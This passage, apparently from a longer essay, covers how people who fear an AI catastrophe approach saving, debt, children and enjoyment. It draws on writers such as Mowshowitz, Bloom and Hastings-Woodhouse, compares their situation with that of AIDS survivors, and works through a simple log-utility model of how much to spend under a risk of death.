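Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks a lethal outcome is very likely if superintelligence comes soon, but he still tells readers to save most of what they otherwise would. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war during the Cold War, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live to retirement. The war didn't happen and the planners grew old, though he thinks their decision was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the world came to war.

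Mowshowitz mainly argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for someone who thinks AI doom is very likely. A normal future might still happen, and a person who isn't ready for it will feel the strain well before it arrives. Their family and employer also need them to be ready. He adds that people who have bet everything on a forecast find it hard to admit it was wrong, so someone who has emptied their savings has a motive to go on expecting doom.

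He applies the same reasoning to debt. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 has to decide what they will do if the world is still there in 2033. If they intend to repay, they must start preparing now, and the loan has gained them little. He makes an exception for mortgages. Retirement savings aren't completely locked away, because an American who needs the money early can usually take it out for a 10% penalty plus tax. He would also have children, because he thinks a short life is much better than none.

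The question came up again on LessWrong in November 2026, in Annapurna's *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the first two people to reply thought stopping was a good idea. One had become more careful with money, and argued that even someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare for the 20% chance of a full lifetime.

### Harvesting, slowing down and having fun

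Ruben Bloom, the new parent who described losing the expectation of a very long life, divides activities into "harvesting" and "sowing". Harvesting is enjoying something good now, such as a meal or an afternoon with his daughter, and sowing is preparing for good things later. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he argues that a likely catastrophe should in theory shift the balance toward harvesting. In practice, he thinks the balance depends mostly on what a person needs to thrive, because people who never enjoy anything stop working well and forget what they were working for.

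Bloom guesses that humanity's chance is around 3% or 5%, but he keeps sowing because the future could be so large and so good that even a small chance of it outweighs most other things. That reasoning supports working to prevent a catastrophe, but not paying into a pension, which will only ever support one household.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes the newsletter *Longer Ramblings*, says she lives in both a "Fast World", where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a "Slow World", where there is always next year. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World and live in the Slow World. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to picture decades of marriage, because she thinks that is what being happy for the friend means. She also dislikes the pity that believers in the Fast World can feel for students with ten-year plans. She warns that people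 who think time is short may end up regretting nights when they drank too much, or "money you wish you hadn't spent".

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that this is a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself thoroughly. Bloom rejects this. He asks whether a person who never thinks about doom is any better off than one who doesn't believe in it, and he would rather feel the dread alongside the pleasure. Hastings-Woodhouse is more convincing about friendship, since it is hard to celebrate a friend's engagement while privately counting down to catastrophe. Her method is riskier for financial decisions, because a person who fully believed in the Slow World would never ask whether to change their plans.

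*Dying with Whimsy*, a post by a LessWrong user, gives the contrary advice. The user expects AI to change everything within one to four years, with even odds of it going well, and regrets having been so attached to delayed gratification and saving for early retirement. They advise readers to take the trip, sing karaoke, spend money on things that improve their lives and wear the cat ears they always wanted. A commenter worried that talking as if doom were nearly certain would do harm.

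Mowshowitz had already answered that a life of fun feels good for a month or perhaps a year and then becomes empty. He offers this as a guess about himself and most people, and neither he nor the whimsical user has data. But one of Catalan's interviewees, a charity worker, called the nearness of death "the magic ingredient" that made people with AIDS work out, with good support, how they really wanted to live. Much of the whimsical list requires little sacrifice, though, and the user also tells readers to keep doing useful work and avoid physical danger because things might turn out fine. Hastings-Woodhouse could therefore take up some of its suggestions, such as wearing cat ears, without leaving the Slow World.

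### How much to spend now

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a risk of death should change a person's spending. Suppose someone has wealth W to spend over two periods of equal length. They will certainly live through the first and have a probability s of living through the second. Their savings earn no interest, and they have no other income. The model also assumes logarithmic utility, which means every doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being, so an extra $1,000 matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one.

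If they spend c in the first period, they have W − c left for the second. They should choose c to make this as large as possible:

ln(c) + s × ln(W − c)

At the best value of c, moving one more dollar between the periods makes no difference:

1/c = s/(W − c), which means W − c = s × c

c = W/(1 + s)

| Chance of living through the second period | Best share to spend in the first | Share left for the second | Cost of ignoring the danger and spending half |
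|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | None |
| 60% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 3% of wealth |
| 10% | 91% | 9% | 32% of wealth |

The last column shows how much wealth a person could lose and still do as well, if they divided the rest in the best way.

A 40% chance of death raises spending in the first period by only a quarter, from 50% of wealth to 62.5%. A saved dollar has a 40% chance of never being used, which is a reason to spend it now. But each extra dollar spent now brings less pleasure than the one before, and each dollar taken from the later period is a greater loss than the last. For a person with $100,000, the two effects balance at $62,500 spent and $37,500 saved.

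Panic is also a more expensive mistake than denial at these odds. If a person with a 60% chance of surviving spends half their wealth, as if nothing were wrong, the effect is about the same as losing 3% of it. If they spend 91%, as if they were almost certain to die, it is like losing 26%. For someone whose chance of survival really is 10%, denial is the more expensive mistake.

Under the formula, the 210 patients at the HIV clinic, 44% of whom lived for more than 25 years, should have spent about 69% of their wealth and saved the rest. For Soares, the amount depends on how far away retirement is. With a 50% chance of surviving until then, he should spend two-thirds of his wealth. If the danger stayed at 50% per decade for three decades, his chance of surviving would be one in eight, and he should spend 89% and still save 11%.

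### What the model leaves out

Income in the second period can change the answer. Someone with $100,000 and a 60% chance of survival should spend all of it now if they can count on at least $60,000 of other income later. If Musk is right about abundance, everyone will have that income. If AI takes people's jobs and nobody shares the profits with them, savings may be all they have, and they should spend less now than if they could rely on a wage. The British survivors who were too ill to work and had no pension were in a similar position. The interest rate makes no difference in this model, because a higher return makes saving more attractive but also reduces the amount a person needs to save.

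Skills are a kind of saving that people can't easily spend early. A medical student who drops out in her third year gets no degree for the years she completed. The formula doesn't fit children either, because nobody can have a fraction of a child, and parents care about their children for reasons unrelated to spending.

The model also covers only one person and leaves out anyone who depends on them. A man with AIDS who spent everything might leave his partner without rent money, and someone who spent everything out of fear of AI might do the same if they died of something else first. The model also treats s as fixed, while donors and researchers who work on AI risk are trying to raise it for everyone.

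### What people can undo

Survivors of AIDS could undo only some of their preparations for death. People who had planned their own funerals could set the plans aside. Those who had spent their savings in their thirties could start saving again, but with fewer working years left and often in poor health. According to *A cure might help, but it won't erase it all*, long-term survivors in the United States now also live with the lasting effects of early, toxic drugs.

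People who fear AI are mostly healthy, which makes their choices easier to reverse. They can take a long trip, work four days a week for a year or see more of their friends, then return to their old habits if the catastrophe hasn't happened. Someone with a steady job and some savings can pause their pension contributions for two years and save more later, though they may lose the tax relief and any employer contributions. Emptying the pension early costs more because of the withdrawal penalty. They would probably have wanted a fixed-rate mortgage on a house they can afford anyway.

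Large debts are harder to escape when they aren't backed by a house, and an abandoned career is harder to resume in a field that changes quickly. Neglected health may not recover. Friends may not return if a person has spent ten years treating their friends' plans as pointless. Relationships can also end because others have prepared for a death, as when Lindemann's soldier came home to a wife who had already detached herself from him emotionally.

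Waiting to have a child is cautious for only a few years, because never having one is as hard to undo as having one. Some of the Ontario couples had waited since the 1980s, and they still had children because the men had survived, the women were young enough and a clinic was willing to help.
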